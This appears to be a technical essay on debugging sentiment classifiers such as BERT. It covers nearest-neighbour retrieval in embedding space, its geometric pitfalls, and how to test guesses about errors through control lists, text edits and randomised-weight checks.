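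Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience. For a typical pair, though, this shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. Some of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the tone-related part to Llama's internal vectors as it generated text, the tone shifted as intended, and 98.7% of the outputs they evaluated kept the requested sentiment. So even when two texts describe the same event in the same tone and differ mainly in whether it went well, most of the squared distance between them lies outside the shared sentiment direction. In a sentiment classifier's last layers, more of the distance should lie along that direction than in these general-purpose models, since fine-tuning gives the classifier a narrower job.

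A feature can also be prominent in the vectors for reasons unrelated to how much the output depends on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, computing each answer from the penultimate layer with a linear step. In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

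The hard feature took up a small share of the variance, but that didn't mean it mattered less. Shifting the vectors along its direction flipped the network's answer about the hard feature for every test item without changing the answer about the easy feature, and this took a smaller shift than flipping the easy answer did. Order of learning explained part of the imbalance, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features that were rarer in the training data also took up less variance.

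Features with more variance have more influence on which texts are nearest neighbours. Along any one direction, the average squared difference between two random texts is twice the variance, so a feature with ten times the variance contributes ten times as much to a typical squared distance. A sentiment classifier might have learned both that insults go with negative reviews and that a retraction cancels them. If insults account for more of the variance, the neighbours will mostly be insulting reviews, even for a text whose label depended on the retraction. This example is only loosely comparable to these experiments, because each feature in them had its own output, while both features in the sentiment classifier would affect the same output.

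Sometimes the imbalance favours the harder feature. Some of the image networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although colour was easier to learn. When the researchers compared whole networks by the distances between their vectors, switching to cosine distance didn't remove the problem. Some networks that computed hard features still looked more like networks computing only easy ones than like other networks computing hard features. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues still think such analyses are worth doing, since the features that stand out often do affect the output. The risk is that someone finds a real feature, stops looking, and misses a less prominent one that mattered as much.

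### The same classifier with different neighbours

A classifier's outputs don't determine its neighbours. Suppose someone multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix *A* and replaces *w* with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, the inverse transpose of *A* times *w*. Every gap stays the same, because

(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* · *Ah* = *w* · *A*⁻¹*Ah* = *w* · *h*

A two-dimensional example shows what happens to the neighbours. Let *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0, and let *A* multiply the first dimension by 10 and the second by 0.1, so that *w* becomes (0.1, 0).

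| Text | Original vector | Distance from query | New vector | New distance | Logit gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.2, 0) | – | (2, 0) | – | 0.2 |
| Text *a* | (0.2, 3) | 3 | (2, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Text *b* | (−0.2, 0) | 0.4 | (−2, 0) | 4 | −0.2 |

Before the change, the nearest neighbour is *b*, which gets the opposite label to the query. After the change, it is *a*, which has the same gap as the query. The margin guarantee holds both times, but its radius grows from 0.2, which covers neither text, to 2, which covers *a*. Cosine similarity ranks *a* first both times, but the similarity between *a* and the query rises from 0.07 to 0.99.

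A network's architecture determines whether it could arrive at the second version without an extra step. If the last operation before *h* is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changing the weights before it is enough to multiply any single dimension by a positive number. In the standard BERT classifier, that last operation keeps every number between −1 and 1, so a tenfold stretch would need an added linear step. In either case, both versions give the same output for any text.

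With only two labels, a model's outputs constrain its embeddings even less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) sets out a theorem that if two models always output the same probabilities, their embeddings must be related by an invertible linear map, provided that the embeddings and the labels' weight vectors vary in every dimension. That requires more labels than dimensions. A language model that chooses among some 50,000 tokens can easily meet this condition, and for such models *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that angles between final-layer vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. A sentiment classifier with two labels and 768 dimensions fails the condition. Its outputs determine only one number per text, the gap between the two labels' scores, and an encoder could arrange the texts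 in any pattern across the remaining 767 directions without changing those outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues also proved that two models can give almost identical probabilities even when their embeddings are far from linearly related. They observed a similar effect in CIFAR-10 image classifiers, which had similar accuracy but quite dissimilar embeddings.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works out a version of the rescaling problem for recommender systems. Its models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one dimension of all the user vectors by some number and dividing the same dimension of all the item vectors by that number leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the cosine similarities between items.

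A model's scaling depends on regularisation, a penalty on large values during training. When the penalty applies to the product of the user and item parameters, all the permitted scalings do equally well in training. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one of them gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. When the penalty applies to user and item vectors separately, it fixes the scaling, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the result is the best measure of similarity in meaning. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers often have different penalties. If so, a routine training setting such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could change the film site's neighbour list with little effect on the labels.

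Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault and that cosine similarity is sound when training keeps every vector at length 1. Rescaling the dimensions unequally would then change some vectors' lengths, so the ambiguity disappears. Bouhsine says that contrastive encoders such as sentence-transformers, the family that includes Sentence-BERT, meet this condition. But this argument is of little help with a sentiment classifier that has a plain linear final step. Bouhsine concedes that ordinary deep networks suffer from the distortion and that scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't undo it. With two labels, an encoder could also rearrange even length-1 vectors in directions at right angles to *w* without affecting any output.

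The film site runs one classifier with one set of weights, and its neighbour list is a fact about that classifier. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, and hold that such a fact is specific to those weights and the procedure that produced them. Anyone making a broader claim has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. Among linear changes to the vectors, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are sure to preserve nearest neighbours.

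In the worked example, the text's nearest neighbour differs between the two versions of the classifier, but it is hard to see what reason for the label could have changed. Both versions do the same calculations on the words of the text until the last step, where one change of scale cancels another. A developer might answer that one set of weights is what needs debugging, and that two classifiers can give the same outputs for different reasons. That is true in general, but it doesn't seem to explain the change of neighbour here.

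### Leaving out the boundary

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. An explanation can draw on the decision boundary, the case in question and the training data. Explaining by similar cases relates the case to the training data and makes essentially no use of the boundary. The distance between two texts therefore doesn't show whether moving one of them that far could change its label, which it might near the boundary but never would far from it. For example, the margin guarantee ensures that moving a review by a distance of 2 won't change its label if the review lies 4.6 from the boundary, but not if it lies 0.5 from it.

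Dodge also notes that an explanation by similar cases can contradict the prediction it is meant to support. In an earlier study of reoffending predictions, which Dodge co-wrote, this happened in 16% of the test cases, where fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. Leaving out one feature can also reorder the neighbours. Dodge concludes that such explanations are sound only for *k*-nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar models. As an alternative, Dodge discusses reporting which changes to the input would change the label, which relates the case directly to the boundary. Dodge's paper cites user studies in which people disliked explanations by similar cases, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on them.

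That argument applies in full to the film-site table, which lists only similarities and stored labels, but a developer who has the classifier's weights can add the missing information about the boundary. Suppose the top neighbour has a gap of −2.5 and is 2.0 away from the misjudged review by Euclidean distance. Its gap differs from the misjudged review's by 0.2, which corresponds to 0.4 along *w*, or 4% of the squared distance. Nearly all of the difference between the two reviews therefore has no effect on the final step. Now suppose the mislabelled review has a gap of −1.1 and is 3.0 away from the misjudged review. It differs by 2.4 along *w*, or 64% of the squared distance, and the classifier gives it a probability of only 0.75 for "negative".

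The gaps are the figures to rely on here because, unlike the distances and percentages, they stay the same under any change of scale. Adding the gaps to the display answers part of Dodge's objection by showing where each neighbour lies relative to the boundary, but it doesn't show which words put the neighbour there.

### When training arranges the last layer around the labels

Dodge's examples measure similarity by recorded facts about people, such as a driver's age and mileage. Someone who favours neighbour retrieval could reply that a classifier's last layer is different because training arranges it around the task, and there is good evidence that it does. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) compared the concepts encoded in language models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on SST-2 moved the concepts in the higher layers towards the positive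 and negative labels. The same happened with hate-speech detection, but not with natural language inference.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) studied clusters of token vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R models fine-tuned for sentiment. In the last layer, most clusters were class-based, meaning over 90% of their tokens came from sentences with the same label. Lower layers had few such clusters, and the change was abrupt. A method for matching a vector to the correct cluster was right only 32% of the time at BERT's ninth layer, mainly because class-based clusters were scarce, and 99.6% of the time at its tenth. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) also found that BERT's features became more specific to the task in later layers.

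If this process continues far enough, it ends in neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described it in networks whose training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer vectors of examples with the same label converge towards their average until the variation among them is negligible. The weight vectors of the final step line up with these class averages, and the classifier comes to assign each example to the class with the nearest average, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains.

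The reply to Dodge succeeds in that limit. With two labels, *w* runs parallel to the line between the two class averages. The training texts differ only along that line, so distance and decision agree perfectly. But all the negative training reviews sit at a single point, equally far from the misjudged review. The search therefore picks five out of thousands by tiny numerical differences, and the five are sure to share only the label "negative", which the developer already knew.

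Sentiment classifiers probably stop well short of this, because developers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes through the data. The classifiers also differ in how far they go. Rudman and colleagues found that on SST-2, one dimension accounted for nearly the whole decision in GPT-2 but far less of it in RoBERTa.

Even when a classifier's last-layer vectors seem to collapse into one tight group per label, each group can retain useful detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, for example by giving aeroplanes and dogs the same label, and trained an image classifier on those five labels. Its last-layer vectors formed five tight groups, as neural collapse predicts, but the two original classes still formed separate clusters within each group. They recovered ten classes by clustering the vectors without using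 the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the recovered classes reached 93% accuracy on the original test set, close to what the same type of network achieves when trained on all ten labels. If text classifiers behave similarly, sarcastic reviews might gather in one part of the negative group and complaints about length in another, and a misclassified review's neighbours would show which part it was in.

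The decomposition of distance limits what the developer can infer from the neighbours. Two texts with the same gap differ only in directions at right angles to *w*, so the final step doesn't use anything the neighbours show beyond the label and its probability. That extra information may still be a trace of earlier processing that did affect the label, such as a failure to detect sarcasm, so it is worth testing by editing the text.

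## Reading the neighbours of a wrong prediction and testing the guess by editing the text

A neighbour list is most useful as a source of guesses. The developer reads it, writes down what might have caused the error and checks whether other lists show the same pattern. The test comes last, when the developer edits the text and measures how far the classifier's score moves. Suppose that the film site's classifier labels this invented positive review "negative":

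> Two and a half hours of Ilse Marrick, and I did not want it to end.

The gap between the logits is −2.0, which makes the probability of "negative" 0.88. All ten of the nearest training reviews are labelled "negative". Six of them mention Ilse Marrick, an invented director whose name appears in only 2% of the training reviews. The obvious guess is that the classifier has learned to associate her name with negative reviews.

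The developer should write down the guess in a form specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "with another director's name, the gap will rise by at least 1". A vaguer version, such as "the name has something to do with it", would fit almost any result. Writing the guess down before looking further also helps, because people readily find patterns in lists of sentences.

### Comparing the list with control lists

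In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took BERT without fine-tuning, listed the ten sentences with the highest values in single dimensions of its final-layer vector, and asked people to look for patterns in each list. For dimension 221, the top sentences from a Quora dataset were questions about what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of what the dimension encodes.

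This was typical of the dimensions, which averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Directions chosen at random produced patterns in 82% of lists, and BERT's own dimensions did in 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the shape of the space. Each dataset fills its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be alike. The sentences at the far end of any direction often come from one cluster, so they share something whether or not the direction encodes it. Neighbour lists always have this problem, because the search selects texts that are close together.

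Some of the lists contained randomly drawn sentences, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random lists, and one of the two found a pattern in another 38%. When a random list did seem to have a pattern, about five of its ten sentences fitted it on average. "Six of the ten have something in common" is therefore weak evidence until the developer has counted the same feature in other lists. For the Marrick review, the counts might look like this (again invented):

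| List of ten reviews | Reviews that name Marrick |
|---|---|
| Neighbours of the misjudged review | 6 |
| Random negative training reviews, average of 20 lists | 0.3 |
| Neighbours of correctly classified positive reviews that name Marrick, average of 20 lists | 5.7 |

The random negative reviews, the control most people would think of, rule out chance as the explanation for the six mentions. But the last row weakens the guess considerably, because reviews of Marrick's films have other reviews of her films as neighbours even when the classifier gets them right. Six mentions are therefore what one would expect for any review that names her. Her name could still have contributed to the error, since other words may have outweighed it in the correctly classified reviews.

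Names strongly affect general-purpose encoders too. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story in different words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird for food. Thirteen of 14 encoders placed the two Alejandro stories closer together than the two about feeding the bird. The researchers also took summaries of film plots and made 20 versions of each with different names of people and countries. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same plot ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder. If the film site's search used one of these encoders, a list full of Marrick reviews would not be surprising.

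### Editing the text

The developer now makes several edits that should leave the review positive, and runs the classifier on each version. The table gives two possible sets of results, both invented, for the same neighbour list.

| Version of the review | Gap, case A | Gap, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "Two and a half hours" becomes "A hundred and fifty minutes" | −1.9 | −2.1 |
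| Another director's name, average of five names | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| "did not want it to end" becomes "wanted it to go on" | +1.4 | −1.8 |

The change to the running time is a control edit. It is unrelated to the guess, so it shows roughly how much the gap moves when any few words change. In case A, swapping the name moves the gap no more than the control edit does. Rewording the sentence to avoid the negation moves the gap by 3.4 and flips the label to "positive". The guess about Marrick was therefore wrong, and the error comes from the phrase "did not want it to end".

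The developer would learn more by deleting only the word "not", which leaves "I did want it to end". That is a complaint, so a good classifier should label it negative. If this one switches to "positive", it probably treats "not" as a sign of negative sentiment regardless of what the word negates.

Repeating the neighbour search after the name swap is also useful. If only one of the ten new neighbours in case A mentions Marrick, then the name largely determined the original list but hardly affected the label. This can happen because the distance includes differences that the classifier's final step ignores.

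In case B, the name is the cause, because swapping it alone turns the label positive, while removing the negation has almost no effect. To confirm this, the developer can put Marrick's name into 100 correctly classified positive reviews of other directors' films. If the gap falls in most of them, the classifier has a general problem with the name. If it falls only in this review, the problem comes from some combination of the name and the words around it.

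The gap is a better measure than the probability, which hardly changes when the classifier is very confident. A shift in the gap from −6 to −4 is substantial, but it changes the probability of "negative" only from 0.998 to 0.982. The developer should also try combining edits. If the name and the negation are each enough to produce the label, removing only one may leave the label unchanged, and a developer who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

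Testing a guess with one replacement name isn't enough, because that name may have associations of its own. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put the names of controversial public figures into online comments and ran a sentiment model that scores from −1 to +1. "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60. Across four sets of 1,000 comments, the most and least favourable names for the same comment differed by 0.36 to 0.42 on average, although the standard deviation was only 0.07 or 0.08. Most swaps therefore changed the score little, but an unlucky choice of name could change it enough to be mistaken for a finding. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) also matched the gender of each replacement name to the original, so that a change of gender couldn't account for the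 result.

Some names affect the meaning of a sentence. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get different scores. In a film review, "worthy of Hitchcock" is praise, and replacing Hitchcock with an unknown director weakens it.

### From one edit to a test set

Editing one review doesn't show whether the classifier has the same problem elsewhere, so the developer needs to test many edits of the same kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool for writing such tests. Its templates have slots for words, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and the tool fills them in every combination. Some CheckList tests make a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing a name, while others make one that should push the score in a known direction, such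 as adding an insult.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied these tests to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2. Changing a person's name in an airline tweet changed the prediction in 6.6% of cases for BERT and 2.4% for RoBERTa. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a sentence contrasted the writer's opinion with other people's, BERT failed 38.8% of the time and RoBERTa 30.0%. The brother's warning in the first misjudged film review poses the same difficulty. The name swaps used real tweets and the other tests used short constructed sentences, so the failure rates are not directly comparable. They are still a good reason to try editing negation and reported opinion when no neighbour points to either.

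Researchers have also edited whole reviews by hand. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a group of texts made by changing a test example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. One IMDB reviewer wrote that a film's "premise is promising" but that it "fails miserably". In the edited version, the premise is perfect and the film succeeds. BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the 488 edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read.

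Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can reveal a fault near an example but can't rule one out, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also advise against watching a model's output while writing the edits, since this biases the set towards that model's quirks. A developer investigating one error has to watch the output because they are looking for those quirks, but the resulting edits are a poor basis for comparing that classifier with another.

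Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, the workers inserted qualifiers, hinted at sarcasm, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". When two people edited the same review, their edits overlapped by only about a quarter. Edits in many different places can evidently reverse a review's sentiment, which is another reason to try more than one.

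The researchers then trained classifiers either on 1,707 original reviews or on those reviews plus their edited versions. The table gives the accuracy of three models. The SVM uses word counts, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text in both directions.

| Model | Trained on originals: original / edited test reviews | Trained on both: original / edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
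| SVM | 80.0% / 51.0% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

An SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned, among other things, to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaints. People reversing a review's sentiment leave its genre alone, so in the combined data "horror" appears equally in both classes and no longer predicts sentiment. BERT relied much less on such cues. When trained on as many original reviews as there were reviews in the combined data, BERT reached only 86.1% on the edited reviews, so having twice as much training data probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. It scored 90.2% on the original reviews, slightly more than when trained on the combined data.

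### What a pattern in the list can suggest

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list several sources of bugs, including wrong labels, spurious cues, too little training data, and test texts unlike those in training. A neighbour list can hint at any of these, but it may only reflect a shared subject, which is not a bug.

| Pattern in the list | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's text plainly contradicts its stored label | Wrong training label | Read the text again and see what the classifier now predicts for it |
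| A name, rating, genre word or stock phrase is much more common than in the control lists | Spurious cue | Swap it in this text and insert it into others |
| The neighbours are unusually distant, or none has the construction that gives the text its meaning | Missing kind of text | Reword the construction and search the training data for it |
| The neighbours share a subject, but so do the neighbours of correctly classified texts | Topic match | Change the subject and keep the opinion |

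In case A, the most likely explanation is that the training data lacks a kind of text. If none of the ten neighbours uses a negation to praise a film, the developer should search the training data for phrases such as "didn't want it to end" and "couldn't fault it". If there are only a handful, adding more is a sensible fix. If there are hundreds, the classifier has already been trained on plenty of examples, and the error has another cause.

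Case B has a close counterpart in real data. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple word-counting classifier on sentences from film reviews. It gave "spielberg" a strongly positive weight and "seagal" (the actor Steven Seagal) a more negative weight than "failure". To distinguish such words from those that really express sentiment, they used neighbours differently. They took a sentence containing the word, removed the word, and searched for the most similar context without it. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive, which suggests that the name doesn't make the sentence positive. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which was negative, so "refreshing" probably does matter.

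Averaging this difference in labels over every sentence containing a word gives an estimate of the word's effect. Poor matches make the estimate unreliable, so Wang and Culotta combined it with measures of match quality and trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. Across four datasets, two of them about toxic comments, this classifier rated a random genuine word as more likely to be genuine than a random spurious one 66% to 82% of the time. The method compares labels that people gave to sentences, so it shows whether a word is a good reason for a label, while the swap shows whether the film site's own classifier relies on the word.

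Some cues are harder to spot than a director's name. According to *CausalSent* (2025), an IMDB review containing the word "love" is 18.4% more likely to be positive. The word often does express praise, but it also appears in complaints about love stories. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a set of newsgroup posts in which some punctuation marks are more common in one class because of the habits of a few writers. People reading a neighbour list for its content would probably overlook the punctuation.

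### A case study in natural language inference

Rajani and colleagues followed most of this procedure with BERT and RoBERTa, but for natural language inference rather than sentiment. The labels are entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction (it rules the second out) and neutral (it does neither). They took the last layer's vector for the start marker, standardised every dimension, and searched for neighbours by Euclidean distance. They trained the models on 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI, on 8,330 pairs that combined these with edited versions by Kaushik and colleagues, or on about 163,000 pairs from ANLI, which people wrote to defeat existing models. They used another dataset, HANS, only for tuning and testing. Its template sentences cause errors in models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words.

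BERT predicted "contradiction" for a pair whose first sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and whose second described his feet as not touching the ground. The correct label was entailment. The four neighbours shown in the paper were all contradictions, and all mentioned colours, mostly of clothes. Rajani and colleagues guessed that BERT had linked colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which scores each word by removing words at random and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction. LIME gave the colours high scores, which is much better evidence than the neighbours alone. A control list of random contradictions would still have helped, because SNLI's first sentences are photo captions, which often mention what people are wearing.

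BERT got this pair right after training on the combined data. The pair's four nearest neighbours were then entailments, and each had a negation in its second sentence, as the test pair did. Rajani and colleagues present this as an improvement, and LIME no longer gave the colours much weight. But the new neighbours are also consistent with BERT having merely replaced one surface pattern with another.

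The edited data did introduce a new cue elsewhere. BERT correctly judged another pair neutral after training on the original data, but called it a contradiction after training on the combined data. Many of the pair's neighbours then contained the word "not", and LIME gave that word the most weight. Rajani and colleagues found that the frequency of "not" had risen from about 37% in the original training data to 60% in the combined data, and that BERT's accuracy on entailments containing a negation was 10% lower after the change. This drop in accuracy shows that a repair can cause new errors, and it is the strongest evidence in the case study because it covers a whole group of texts to which the guess applies.

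They also tested whether frequently retrieved examples mattered to training. They removed the 10% of the original training pairs that appeared most often in lists of 16 neighbours, then retrained BERT. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. When they removed 30%, it fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal. The often-retrieved pairs were therefore more valuable than average, at least for a model with so little training data. But this is weak evidence about whether a given neighbour shaped a given prediction.

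Wrong labels gave clearer results. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the original training pairs. They looked for cases where BERT's prediction differed from the label of the single nearest neighbour, and marked that neighbour as suspect. Of the marked pairs, 84% had wrong labels, and these made up 73% of all the wrong labels. Ranking the pairs by training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each one, would have meant checking about 65% of the data to find as many. Real labelling mistakes are probably harder to find, because people tend to make them on ambiguous texts. The search did find some real mistakes in the edited data, but it also marked pairs whose labels were correct.

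Finally, they let the neighbours choose the label whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. The gains were mostly small. On the original SNLI data, BERT rose from 75.7% to 75.8% and RoBERTa stayed at 82.8%. The largest overall gain was on ANLI, where RoBERTa rose from 44.4% to 47.9%. BERT improved from 18.2% to 24.6% on one especially difficult part of HANS, but that is still very poor for a choice between two answers.

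### Retrieving texts by the words the model weighted

An ordinary neighbour search leaves the reader to work out which shared feature matters. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, reduce this problem by comparing the texts' salience maps, which score each word or piece of a word for its importance to the prediction. They compute the scores from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the vector for that piece. They then represent each text as a vector with one position for every item in the model's vocabulary. They keep the scores of the five most important items, set every other position to zero, and scale the vector to length 1.

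Suppose only two words count in each text. One review has scores of 0.8 for "not" and 0.6 for "end", and another has 0.6 for "not" and 0.8 for "boring". Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, all of it from "not". In case A, this kind of search would probably return reviews in which "not" mattered, and Marrick's name would have little effect on the results because the classifier gave it little weight.

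Ebert and colleagues tried this on a BERT classifier that detects toxic comments. In a sample of 200 errors, they couldn't explain 28 by reading the comment. For each of these, they looked for an explanation in the five nearest training comments that had the wrongly predicted label. They found one for 22 of the 28 when they searched by salience maps, and for 6 when they searched by the last-layer vector of BERT's start marker, as an ordinary search would. For example, one harmless comment ended in a stray "ck", and its neighbours contained swear words that people had broken up to get past filters.

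A simpler method did almost as well. They weighted each word by how strongly it was associated with the predicted class in the data, without using gradients, and found an explanation in 20 cases. They say the difference may not be significant, and that what counts as a good explanation is subjective. Salience maps had a clearer advantage on IMDB reviews. Of 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had called negative, 245 contained a numerical rating. When they sorted the salience maps into five clusters, one cluster contained half of the reviews with ratings, and 98% of the reviews in it had one. When they clustered the start marker's vectors instead, only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had ratings, compared with 10% in the whole sample.

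Ebert and colleagues also edited texts to check their findings. They averaged the salience maps of toxic training comments to find the ten most important words. Inserting one of these words into a harmless comment raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average, and masking one in a toxic comment lowered it by 0.34. For the ten words most strongly associated with toxic comments in the data, the changes were 0.31 and 0.22. The salience scores therefore identified words that the classifier responded to.

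The method depends on those scores being accurate, and another common way of computing them, Integrated Gradients, did poorly on the IMDB ratings. The method also ignores word order, so "not good, just long" and "not long, just good" could get very similar representations. A salience search can therefore find reviews in which a negation mattered but can't show which word it negated, so the developer would still need to edit the text.

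### Searching and editing in one tool

The Language Interpretability Tool, open-source software from Google (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), puts neighbour search, salience maps and text editing on one screen. In a sentiment example, Tenney and colleagues found that a BERT classifier had correctly labelled all 56 sentences containing "not" in a standard set of film-review sentences. They then examined "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier had correctly labelled negative. Salience maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. For this sentence, at least, BERT's prediction depended on both words together.

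Tenney and colleagues used neighbour search on a different task, news summarisation. T5, a text-generating model, had wrongly written that the cricketer Alastair Cook lost the captaincy to a "former captain". They retrieved the 25 nearest training examples, using vectors from the half of T5 that generates text. "Captain" appeared 34 times in these examples, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this to suggest that the training data had made T5 more likely to produce the wrong phrase.

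That explanation may be right, but they only listed the neighbours and did not test it. Almost any search that starts from a story about a captain will find other stories about captains, so the 34 mentions are weak evidence without a count from the neighbours of a correct summary. They could have used the same tool to change "captain" to "manager" in the story and see whether T5 made the same mistake.

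## Checking that the neighbours depend on the model

The search for neighbours of the captaincy story might have returned similar stories even if T5's weights had been random. The list would then show which texts resemble each other, but nothing about what the model had learned. A developer can check for this and a few related faults, mostly without retraining. Failing a check is good evidence against a neighbour method, but passing rules out only the fault it tests for.

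### Repeating the search with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the model randomisation test for saliency maps, which replaces a model's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so an explanation of the model should change when they are replaced. Hanawa and colleagues adapted the test to retrieved training examples. They ranked all the training examples by closeness to each test example, first with the trained model and then with the same network before training. They compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A method that compares only the words scores exactly 1, because it never uses the model.

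Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures on two image datasets, two tables of measurements and two text datasets. The text datasets were TREC, which sorts questions into six types, and AGNews, which sorts news into four topics. The text models were logistic regression and a small Bi-LSTM, so the results cover neither sentiment nor BERT. Cosine similarity in the Bi-LSTM's last layer had a correlation of 0.17 on TREC and 0.07 on AGNews. They counted this measure as passing overall, which seems generous, since its correlation reached 0.60 on one of the tables. The last-layer dot product failed because its correlation reached 0.85 on the other table. The correlations for all five gradient-based measures stayed within 0.1 of zero.

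A correlation over the whole ranking can miss what happens at the top, which is the part a developer reads. With 10,000 training reviews, two rankings could share the same top ten and still have a correlation of only about 0.003 if the rest were unrelated. So it also helps to count how many of the ten nearest reviews stay on the list. One or two will often stay even when the neighbours do depend on the model, because a near-copy of the review is close to it under almost any encoder. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends using several random versions of the model, since one might give a similar explanation by chance.

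Random weights also preserve more of a text than one might expect. Wieting and Kiela (*No Training Required*, 2019) passed pretrained word vectors through LSTMs with random weights and trained only a linear classifier on the output. This method reached 81.5% on SST-2 and their best random method reached 83.0%, compared with 83.5% to 84.6% for three versions of InferSent, a trained sentence encoder of the time. A model with random weights can therefore return quite sensible neighbours if it keeps its word vectors, so the choice of which weights to reset matters.

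| Weights to reset in a BERT classifier | What a nearly unchanged list suggests |
|---|---|
| Final step only | Nothing, because penultimate-layer neighbours don't depend on it |
| Encoder, back to its state before fine-tuning | Training on sentiment had little effect on these neighbours |
| Encoder layers random, word vectors kept | The neighbours mostly reflect vocabulary and related words |
| All weights random | The neighbours mostly reflect shared words |

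For debugging, the weights from before fine-tuning are probably the most informative choice. If the misjudged Marrick review already had six neighbours that named the director when retrieved with those weights, sentiment training didn't make them neighbours.

A ranking that barely changes may still be useful for other purposes. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) scored training passages for the text generator GPT-2 with a gradient-based method called TRAK. They measured how well the scores predicted the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the passages. The rank correlation was 0.161 with scores from the fine-tuned model and 0.182 with scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Scores from a model that had not yet trained on the passages therefore predicted their effect at least as well. But such scores can't show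 what is peculiar to one trained classifier, which a developer wants to know when debugging it.

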